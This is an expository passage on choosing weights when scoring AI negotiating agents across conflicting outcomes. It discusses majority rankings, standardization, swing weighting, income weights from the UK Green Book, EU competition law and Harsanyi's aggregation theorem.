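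Majority rankings were free of cycles in 94% of the cases that Gordienko and colleagues tested, compared with 67% for random rankings of the same size. The result depended on how much the metrics conflicted. When all three metrics measured accuracy, every majority ranking was free of cycles. This fell to 81% when one metric measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. In a separate benchmark that compared accuracy with two measures of computing time, only 40 of 80 data sets gave a ranking without cycles. The four outcomes of cooperation are probably more like these mixed sets of metrics than like three metrics of accuracy.

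A consistent ranking can still be bad because it ignores the size of differences. If agent X earns a dollar more surplus than Y, splits it slightly more evenly and has one fewer dispute in a thousand deals, it beats Y on three outcomes out of four and ranks higher, even if it costs outsiders $300,000 more. An evaluator who worries about rare but serious harm should apply a floor before ranking the agents.

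Small differences can also change a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues took the cases with a consistent ranking by accuracy, speed and length, and let each model's running time vary by up to 5%. In 19% of these cases, some combination of changes within that range would have changed the ranking.

If the majorities form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. In the benchmark with 80 data sets, one model did so in 21 of the 40 data sets without a consistent ranking. If no model does, the evaluator finds the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. This shortened the list in 18 of the remaining 19 data sets. To choose within the group, someone has to say which outcome matters most.

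## Setting the weights, and whose value judgments they carry

A weight is an exchange rate between outcomes. In the earlier example of two sellers who raised their price, the sellers gained 120 and their buyers lost 180. If a dollar lost by a buyer counts as much as *w* dollars gained by the sellers, the price rise is worth 120 − 180*w*. Anyone who sets *w* below two thirds therefore approves of the price rise, because its value is positive.

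Weights are easier to argue about when they are stated as trade-offs. Few people have an opinion on whether outsider welfare deserves 20% or 30% of a composite score, but most could say whether a dollar for a shopper should count for less than 67 cents for a shop. An evaluator can restate other weights the same way, for example by asking how much surplus a firm would give up to have one fewer broken contract in every hundred deals.

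### Equal weights are not neutral

An evaluator who doesn't want to take a position may standardize the outcomes and weight them equally. Standardizing divides each outcome by its standard deviation across the agents, so how much of one outcome offsets a loss in another depends on the spread of the agents she happened to test. If the standard deviation of joint surplus is $200 per deal, an extra $200 per deal counts as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in any other outcome.

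| Standard deviation of outsider welfare | Surplus needed to offset $1 of harm to outsiders |
|---|---|
| $50 | $4.00 |
| $100 | $2.00 |
| $400 | $0.50 |

Adding a few reckless agents to the sample can make harm to outsiders count for less in the composite score. If the spread of outsider welfare rises from $100 to $400, each dollar of harm counts a quarter as much as before.

The spread can also determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent P creates $300 more surplus per deal than agent Q but costs outsiders $100 more. Q ranks higher in the first row of the table, where the extra harm offsets $400 of surplus, and P ranks higher in the second, where it offsets $200. Taking the standard deviations from a fixed reference group keeps the exchange rate constant but doesn't justify it.

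Equal weights are sometimes harmless. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed research on weighting and found little doubt that almost any weights give similar results when the outcomes are uncorrelated or positively correlated. They argued that this doesn't help people choosing between options, because a sensible buyer first drops every option that is no better than another on any outcome and worse on at least one. Among the remaining options, being better on one outcome usually means being worse on another, so the correlations tend to be negative.

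The choice of weights matters more when the outcomes conflict. If two standardized outcomes correlate at 0.5, a composite that weights them 70/30 correlates at 0.97 with one that weights them equally. If the outcomes correlate at −0.8, the two composites correlate at only 0.64. Surplus and outsider welfare may well conflict like this among the agents on a buyer's shortlist.

### Asking people for weights

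The quickest method is to ask experts to divide 100 points among the outcomes, which takes only a few judgments and is easy to understand. But "importance" has no clear meaning until the experts know how much change in each outcome a point represents. Two experts may agree that harm to outsiders matters more than surplus while one is picturing a ruined company and the other a slightly late delivery. Averaging the points can also hide disagreement, since an outcome that gets 28 points from one expert and none from the other averages 14, the same as an outcome that both gave 14.

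In Dailey's study of bank tellers, customer complaints got an average of 14 points out of 100. Six teller supervisors, with an average of 15 years in banking, set that weight, and no customers took part. The supervisors were well placed to answer Dailey's question, which was how relevant each record was to a teller's ability to make change. But their experience didn't qualify them to decide how much a customer's trouble should count against the bank's money. They also couldn't add an outcome to the list, so anything missing from it had a weight of zero.

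People who find it difficult to assign points can rank the outcomes instead, and the evaluator can convert the ranks into weights. John and Edwards give an example in which the true weights of four uncorrelated outcomes are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. Weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give a composite that correlates at 0.98 with the true one, compared with 0.94 for equal weights. The method works less well when outcomes conflict, and a ranking can't show that one outcome matters ten times as much as the next.

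Swing weighting fixes the main problem with points by having the respondent rate specific changes. The evaluator states a range for each outcome, such as from $0 to $1,000 per deal for surplus and from a $200 loss to no loss for outsiders. The respondent imagines an agent at the worst end of every range and picks the outcome she would most like to move to the best end. That change gets 100 points, and she rates the other changes relative to it.

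Suppose a regulator gives 100 points to the $1,000 surplus range and 60 to the $200 outsider range. She values surplus at 100/1,000 = 0.1 points per dollar and outsider welfare at 60/200 = 0.3, so an outsider's dollar counts three times as much as a party's. If the evaluator had used a range of $400 for outsiders, she should have given it twice as many points relative to surplus. Von Nitzsch and Weber found in experiments in 1993 that people tend to adjust too little. If the regulator stuck to 60 points, she would seem to count an outsider's dollar only one and a half times as much as a party's. The evaluator can check for this by asking again with a different range.

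The evaluator can also infer the weights from overall judgments. If a regulator approves a deal that creates $300 of surplus and costs outsiders $100, but rejects one that creates $200 at the same cost, she treats each dollar of cost to outsiders as equal to between $2 and $3 of surplus. With more outcomes, the evaluator shows her many pairs of agents, asks which is better overall, and has a computer find the weights that contradict her choices least often or by the smallest amount. This method doesn't require people to know their own weights, and it reveals choices that no set of weights can explain. But it usually takes many more judgments than the direct methods. If every agent with high surplus also harms outsiders, the regulator's choices may not show whether she was reacting to the surplus or the harm.

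Inferred weights can differ a lot from person to person. Rotundo and Sackett (2002) had 504 managers rate invented employees who differed in how well they did their own tasks, how much they helped in other ways, and how harmful their conduct was. One group of managers gave the most weight to tasks, another gave the most to harmful conduct, and a third weighted the two about equally. Averaging the weights across all 504 managers would have hidden these differences.

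Earlier reviewers reported serious discrepancies between the weights people state and those that researchers infer from their judgments. John and Edwards concluded that newer studies didn't support this, and that the two often agreed well. An evaluator can therefore use swing weights, which are faster, and add a few choices between whole agents as a check.

### Weights from prices and statistics

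Measuring outcomes in dollars makes it possible to add them up without choosing weights explicitly, but it gives more weight to the preferences of people with more money. For outcomes without a price, economists estimate what people would pay, and richer people can pay more.

Suppose two delivery agents must send trucks down one of two streets with the same number of homes. Each household on the richer street would pay $500 a year to avoid the noise, and each household on the poorer street would pay $100. A composite score measured in dollars would be higher if the agents chose the poorer street, even if the noise is equally unpleasant on both.

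Estimates of what people would pay may also be inaccurate. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, warns that answers to survey questions about willingness to pay are often biased or inconsistent. It recommends using them only when there is no robust evidence from people's actual behavior. Market prices can also mislead, for instance when sellers have the power to charge far more than their costs. An evaluator studying whether pricing agents keep prices too high can't use those prices to measure what the product is worth.

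Statistical methods calculate weights from the data. Dailey describes two besides the formulas that Nagle criticized for rewarding reliability or a high correlation with the test. One uses factor analysis to group outcomes that reflect the same thing, so that each group counts only once, but someone still has to decide how to weight the groups. The other chooses the weights that separate the people in the study as much as possible. For AI agents, this second method could give an outcome a large weight just because agents differ on it, and it would give contract-breaking no weight if no agent in the sample ever broke a contract.

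Nagle's objection applies to all of these methods. The data can show how much outcomes vary and how they correlate, but someone has to judge how relevant each outcome is to success.

### Whose weights

The people who could supply that judgment have different interests.

| Whose weights | What they would probably favor | Claim to authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Outcomes that help sell the agent | Builds the agent and can change its behavior | Gains from a good score |
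| Deploying firm | Its own share of the surplus, few disputes | Pays for the agent and answers for what it does | Bears little of the harm to others |
| Counterparty | A larger share for itself, kept promises | Has to agree to every deal | Has no more reason than the firm to protect outsiders |
| Outsiders | Avoiding losses to themselves | Bear losses they never agreed to | Give up nothing when a valuable deal fails |
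| Regulator | Whatever its mandate covers | Has legal powers and answers to the public | May ignore harm outside its mandate or its borders |
| Public panel | Depends on who is on it | Includes people who could be in any of these positions | Knows little about the trade, and depends on whoever writes the questions |

A deploying firm would have to care quite a lot about others before the weights it chose protected them. Suppose the manufacturer in the valve case counts each dollar the other two firms gain or lose as *v* dollars of its own. In thousands of dollars, agent A is then worth 900 + 100*v* − 300*v* to the manufacturer, and agent B is worth 500 + 350*v*. The manufacturer prefers A unless *v* is above about 0.73.

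Asking outsiders to set the weights corrects this, but they have a reason to exaggerate. If the smaller company knows that the evaluator will use its answer, it can claim that a dollar of its losses outweighs a thousand dollars of anyone else's gains, since it has nothing to lose if the contract fails. The manufacturer has the opposite incentive. Asking each company how much money it would pay or accept discourages exaggeration, but again gives the richer one an advantage.

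A panel of people who don't know which side they will be on has less reason to exaggerate. In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from around the world rank model responses, and compared their preferences with its own specification of how its models should behave. An evaluator could use a similar method for negotiating agents by having panelists choose between whole deals and inferring how much of one outcome they would trade for another. The evaluator would have to show panelists the losses to outsiders as clearly as the gains to the parties, and would ideally let outsiders help write the descriptions.

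Who should set the weights depends on the decision being made. A firm that buys an agent for its own use can reasonably apply its own weights, within the law. If a regulator certifies agents for a whole market, the weights should come from a body that answers to the people who bear the losses, because they had no part in choosing the agent. A developer's weights are useful mainly for explaining what the developer was trying to build.

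### Competition law

Legislators have faced a similar problem with agreements between firms, which can benefit the firms and harm everyone else. Article 101 of the EU treaty, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), prohibits agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its third paragraph allows an exception. As EUR-Lex's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101(3) TFEU (formerly Article 81(3) TEC)* summarizes it, an agreement has to meet four conditions:

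- It helps to improve the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
- Its restrictions are essential to achieving those benefits.
- It doesn't let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

*Reinvigorating the Role of Article 101(3) Under Regulation 1/2003* explains that the conditions are cumulative. Each therefore works as a floor, and an agreement that fails one is unlawful however well it does on the others. Firms also can't wait for an official to do the weighing, because an agreement that fails the conditions is prohibited without any prior decision, according to guidelines in the Official Journal of the European Union. In September 2026, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines with a matching list of conditions for the conduct of dominant firms,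 including verifiable efficiencies and a fair share for consumers.

Floors don't remove the need for an exchange rate, because someone has to decide what share is fair. *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?*, a memo from the Dutch competition authority (ACM), discusses whether consumers who lose from an agreement meant to help the environment must be fully compensated, and whether benefits in a different market can count. Competition authorities have debated both questions. Suppose delivery firms agree to use cleaner trucks, which costs each customer $2 and gives residents near the depots cleaner air. Whether the agreement gives consumers a fair share may depend on whether those residents count as consumers.

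An evaluator has to answer the same two questions about outsider welfare. If she requires full compensation and doesn't let one outsider's gain offset another's loss, she sets a floor of zero for each outsider. If she adds up their gains and losses, she uses an exchange rate of one to one between outsiders.

Economists usually describe the underlying choice as one between two standards. Under a consumer-welfare standard, an authority gives sellers' profits no weight and approves an arrangement only if buyers don't lose. Under a total-welfare standard, it adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a dollar counts the same for a seller as for a buyer. The price rise in the earlier example fails both standards. But suppose working together also reduces the sellers' costs from 8 to 7 per unit. Their profit then rises by 200, from 200 to (12 − 7) × 80 = 400, while the buyers still lose 180.

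| Standard | Weight on sellers | Weight on buyers | Value of the arrangement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer welfare | 0 | 1 | −180 | Reject |
| Total welfare | 1 | 1 | +20 | Approve |

Both standards use the same figures, so the facts of the case don't determine which one to use. An evaluator who reports "welfare" without naming the standard therefore leaves out the weights.

### Income weights in the Green Book

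The UK government goes further than a total-welfare standard by letting analysts give more weight to people with lower incomes. *The Green Book 2026* provides this formula:

welfare weight = (median income of the population / median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust the incomes for household size and makeup. The exponent of 1.3, taken from a review of international evidence, is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. It plays the same role as ε in Atkinson's measure.

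| Group's median income | Weight |
|---|---|
| Half the national median | 2.462 |
| Equal to the national median | 1.000 |
| Twice the national median | 0.406 |

A pound gained by the poorest of these groups therefore counts six times as much as one gained by the richest. If the two streets in the truck example had incomes of half and twice the median, the weighted cost of the noise per household would be about 246 on the poorer street (100 × 2.462) and 203 on the richer one (500 × 0.406), so the trucks would take the richer street instead.

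The formula applies to households, so an evaluator has to work out which people bear a firm's losses. Suppose the smaller valve company's owners bear $200,000 of its $300,000 loss and its customers bear $100,000 through higher prices. If the owners have twice the median income and the customers have half, the weighted losses are about $81,000 for the owners and $246,000 for the customers. The total rises only slightly, to $327,000, but the customers' share rises from a third to three quarters.

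Several of the *Green Book*'s rules would also suit a report on AI agents. Analysts must show weighted results next to unweighted ones, so that a minister can see what the weights changed. They should also calculate switching values, the points at which a key assumption would change the recommendation. A reversal point is a switching value for a weight. When a benefit has no price, they can work out how large it would have to be to make a project worthwhile, then explain whether that is likely. Under the guidance, they also shouldn't dismiss a project for having a ratio of benefits to costs below some threshold, because a single summary measure can't capture everything that matters.

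The *Green Book* also makes a value judgment about who counts. Its appraisals normally cover only UK residents, with exceptions such as foreign aid. If the manufacturer and the supplier were British and the smaller company French, a British appraisal would normally leave out its $300,000 loss. Agent A's contract would then be worth $1 million and B's $850,000, so A would win. No income weight could correct this, because the French company's weight is already zero. AI agents can easily trade across borders, so an evaluator should list the people she leaves out as well as those she includes.

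### Harsanyi's weighted sum and Sen's reply

The *Green Book* adds up weighted gains and losses without arguing that a sum is the right form. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a sum in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society should also rank them by expected utility, and that society should be indifferent between two prospects if everyone is. From these assumptions he proved that the value society puts on a prospect must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

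The last assumption implies that society's value for a prospect can depend only on the individuals' utilities. The others imply that a coin flip between two prospects has a value exactly halfway between theirs, both for each person and for society. So if everyone's utility for a prospect is halfway between their utilities for two others, society's value for it must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, possibly with a constant added, has this property.

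The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for making them equal. He claimed that a person choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the one she chose, would pick the one with the highest average utility. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three valve firms would expect about $233,000 from agent A's contract and $283,000 from B's. If she cared only about the average amount of money, she would prefer B.

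Amartya Sen replied that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose under risk, and that nothing in the proof shows they also measure how well off people are. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with well-being of 100 and 0 have utilities that add up to 10, while two people with 50 each have utilities that add up to 14.1. Total well-being is 100 in both cases, but a society that adds up utilities prefers the equal distribution. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with an exchange rate that depends on how well off each person already is.

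Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's assumption about society's choices. If two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But if society values the two outcomes equally, Harsanyi's assumptions require it to value the coin toss the same as either outcome.

Harsanyi's argument gives an evaluator only limited support, because it adds up the welfare of different people, while a composite score adds up different outcomes. Joint surplus and outsider welfare are at least totals of people's gains and losses, but fairness and dispute avoidance are not. In Harsanyi's framework, a broken contract matters only because it makes somebody worse off, and if the evaluator has already subtracted that loss from surplus, a separate penalty counts it twice. Someone who thinks a broken promise or an unequal split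 is bad in itself can keep the separate terms, but has to defend them on other grounds.

### Objections to choosing weights

Some people would rather learn the weights from data, but this still requires a value judgment in choosing the raters. An evaluator could collect thousands of overall ratings of negotiations and calculate how strongly each outcome affects them. If the raters are the parties to the deals, they may never hear about the losses to outsiders, and the calculated weight on outsider welfare will be close to zero. Dailey noted that even where the methods for calculating weights are fairly objective, the person evaluating the test has to choose between them.

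Data can still settle part of the disagreement, such as how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. The *Green Book*'s exponent of 1.3 comes from evidence on that question. Research can't show whether a government should give more weight to a pound that does more good, or whether foreigners should count.

An evaluator who reports each outcome separately lets her readers decide how to weigh the outcomes against each other. But she still makes other value judgments that affect the result, and she should state them. One is the choice of baseline, which determined whether the buyers in the price example had gained or lost. She also decides which outcomes to measure, who counts as an outsider and, for fairness, what share each party deserves.

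The most serious objection is that evaluators have no standing to choose the weights. Nobody elected them, and an expert in testing has no special knowledge of how much a small company's loss should count. An evaluator therefore has good reason not to publish a single official score based on her own weights, but she can still calculate the results of using other people's. Where the law already sets a limit, she can apply it and cite the law. If nobody will give her any weights, she can publish results for a wide range of them and leave out the overall score.

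### When the parties disagree

The evaluator can produce a useful result even if the parties never agree on the weights. She first gets them to agree on the facts, including the units, baselines and range of each outcome. She then asks each party for swing weights over those ranges and checks the answers by having the party choose between whole agents a few times. Parties that aren't sure can give a range of weights, and any party can add a floor.

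She should not average the weights, because the result depends on how she phrases the question, and either party can move it by exaggerating. Suppose the manufacturer thinks an outsider's dollar is worth 50 cents of surplus and the smaller company thinks it is worth $8. The average is $4.25. If she instead asks how much outsider welfare a dollar of surplus is worth, the manufacturer's answer becomes $2 and the smaller company's becomes 12.5 cents. The average is then about $1.06, which makes an outsider's dollar worth about 94 cents of surplus.

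Correlating the parties' weights doesn't show how far they agree either. In an example from John and Edwards, one person puts 99.99% of the weight on the first of two outcomes and 0.01% on the second, while another splits the weight almost exactly in half. The two sets of weights correlate perfectly, though the two people could disagree about most decisions. Comparing the conclusions that follow from each party's weights is better.

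The two cooperation tests from the section on weights illustrate this. The original test predicts surplus, fairness and dispute avoidance better than its rival. But its high scorers tend to harm outsiders, while the rival's high scorers tend to treat them slightly better than average. Suppose the parties weight the first three outcomes equally in standardized units and disagree only about how much weight to give outsider welfare. The standard deviations are again $200 for surplus and $100 for outsider welfare. The exchange rates are invented, and the regulator has given a range.

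| Party | Surplus that offsets $1 of harm to outsiders | Validity of the original test | Validity of the rival | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $0.50 | 0.44 | 0.26 | Original |
| Supplier | $1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | Original |
| Regulator, low end | $2 | 0.37 | 0.30 | Original |
| Regulator, high end | $4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Rival |
| Smaller company | $8 | 0.05 | 0.24 | Rival |

If these figures came from 200 independent agents, even the rival test's lowest validity would have a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.37. The parties can therefore agree that the rival test predicts, at least moderately well, what each of them cares about. They can't agree on this for the original test, because its validity for the smaller company could easily be zero.

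The manufacturer and the smaller company disagree about which test is better. The two tests are equally valid when $1 of harm to outsiders offsets $3 of surplus, so they only have to settle whether the right figure is above or below $3, not whether it is 50 cents or $8. The regulator's range includes $3, so it has to narrow that range before it can choose. The evaluator should also calculate an interval for the difference in validity between the tests, because a small difference could be due to chance.

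If the parties still disagree, whoever has authority over the use of the test should decide. The manufacturer can choose the original test to screen agents for its own purchasing department. A regulator certifying agents for the whole valve market has to say publicly whether a dollar lost by an outsider outweighs three dollars gained by the parties.
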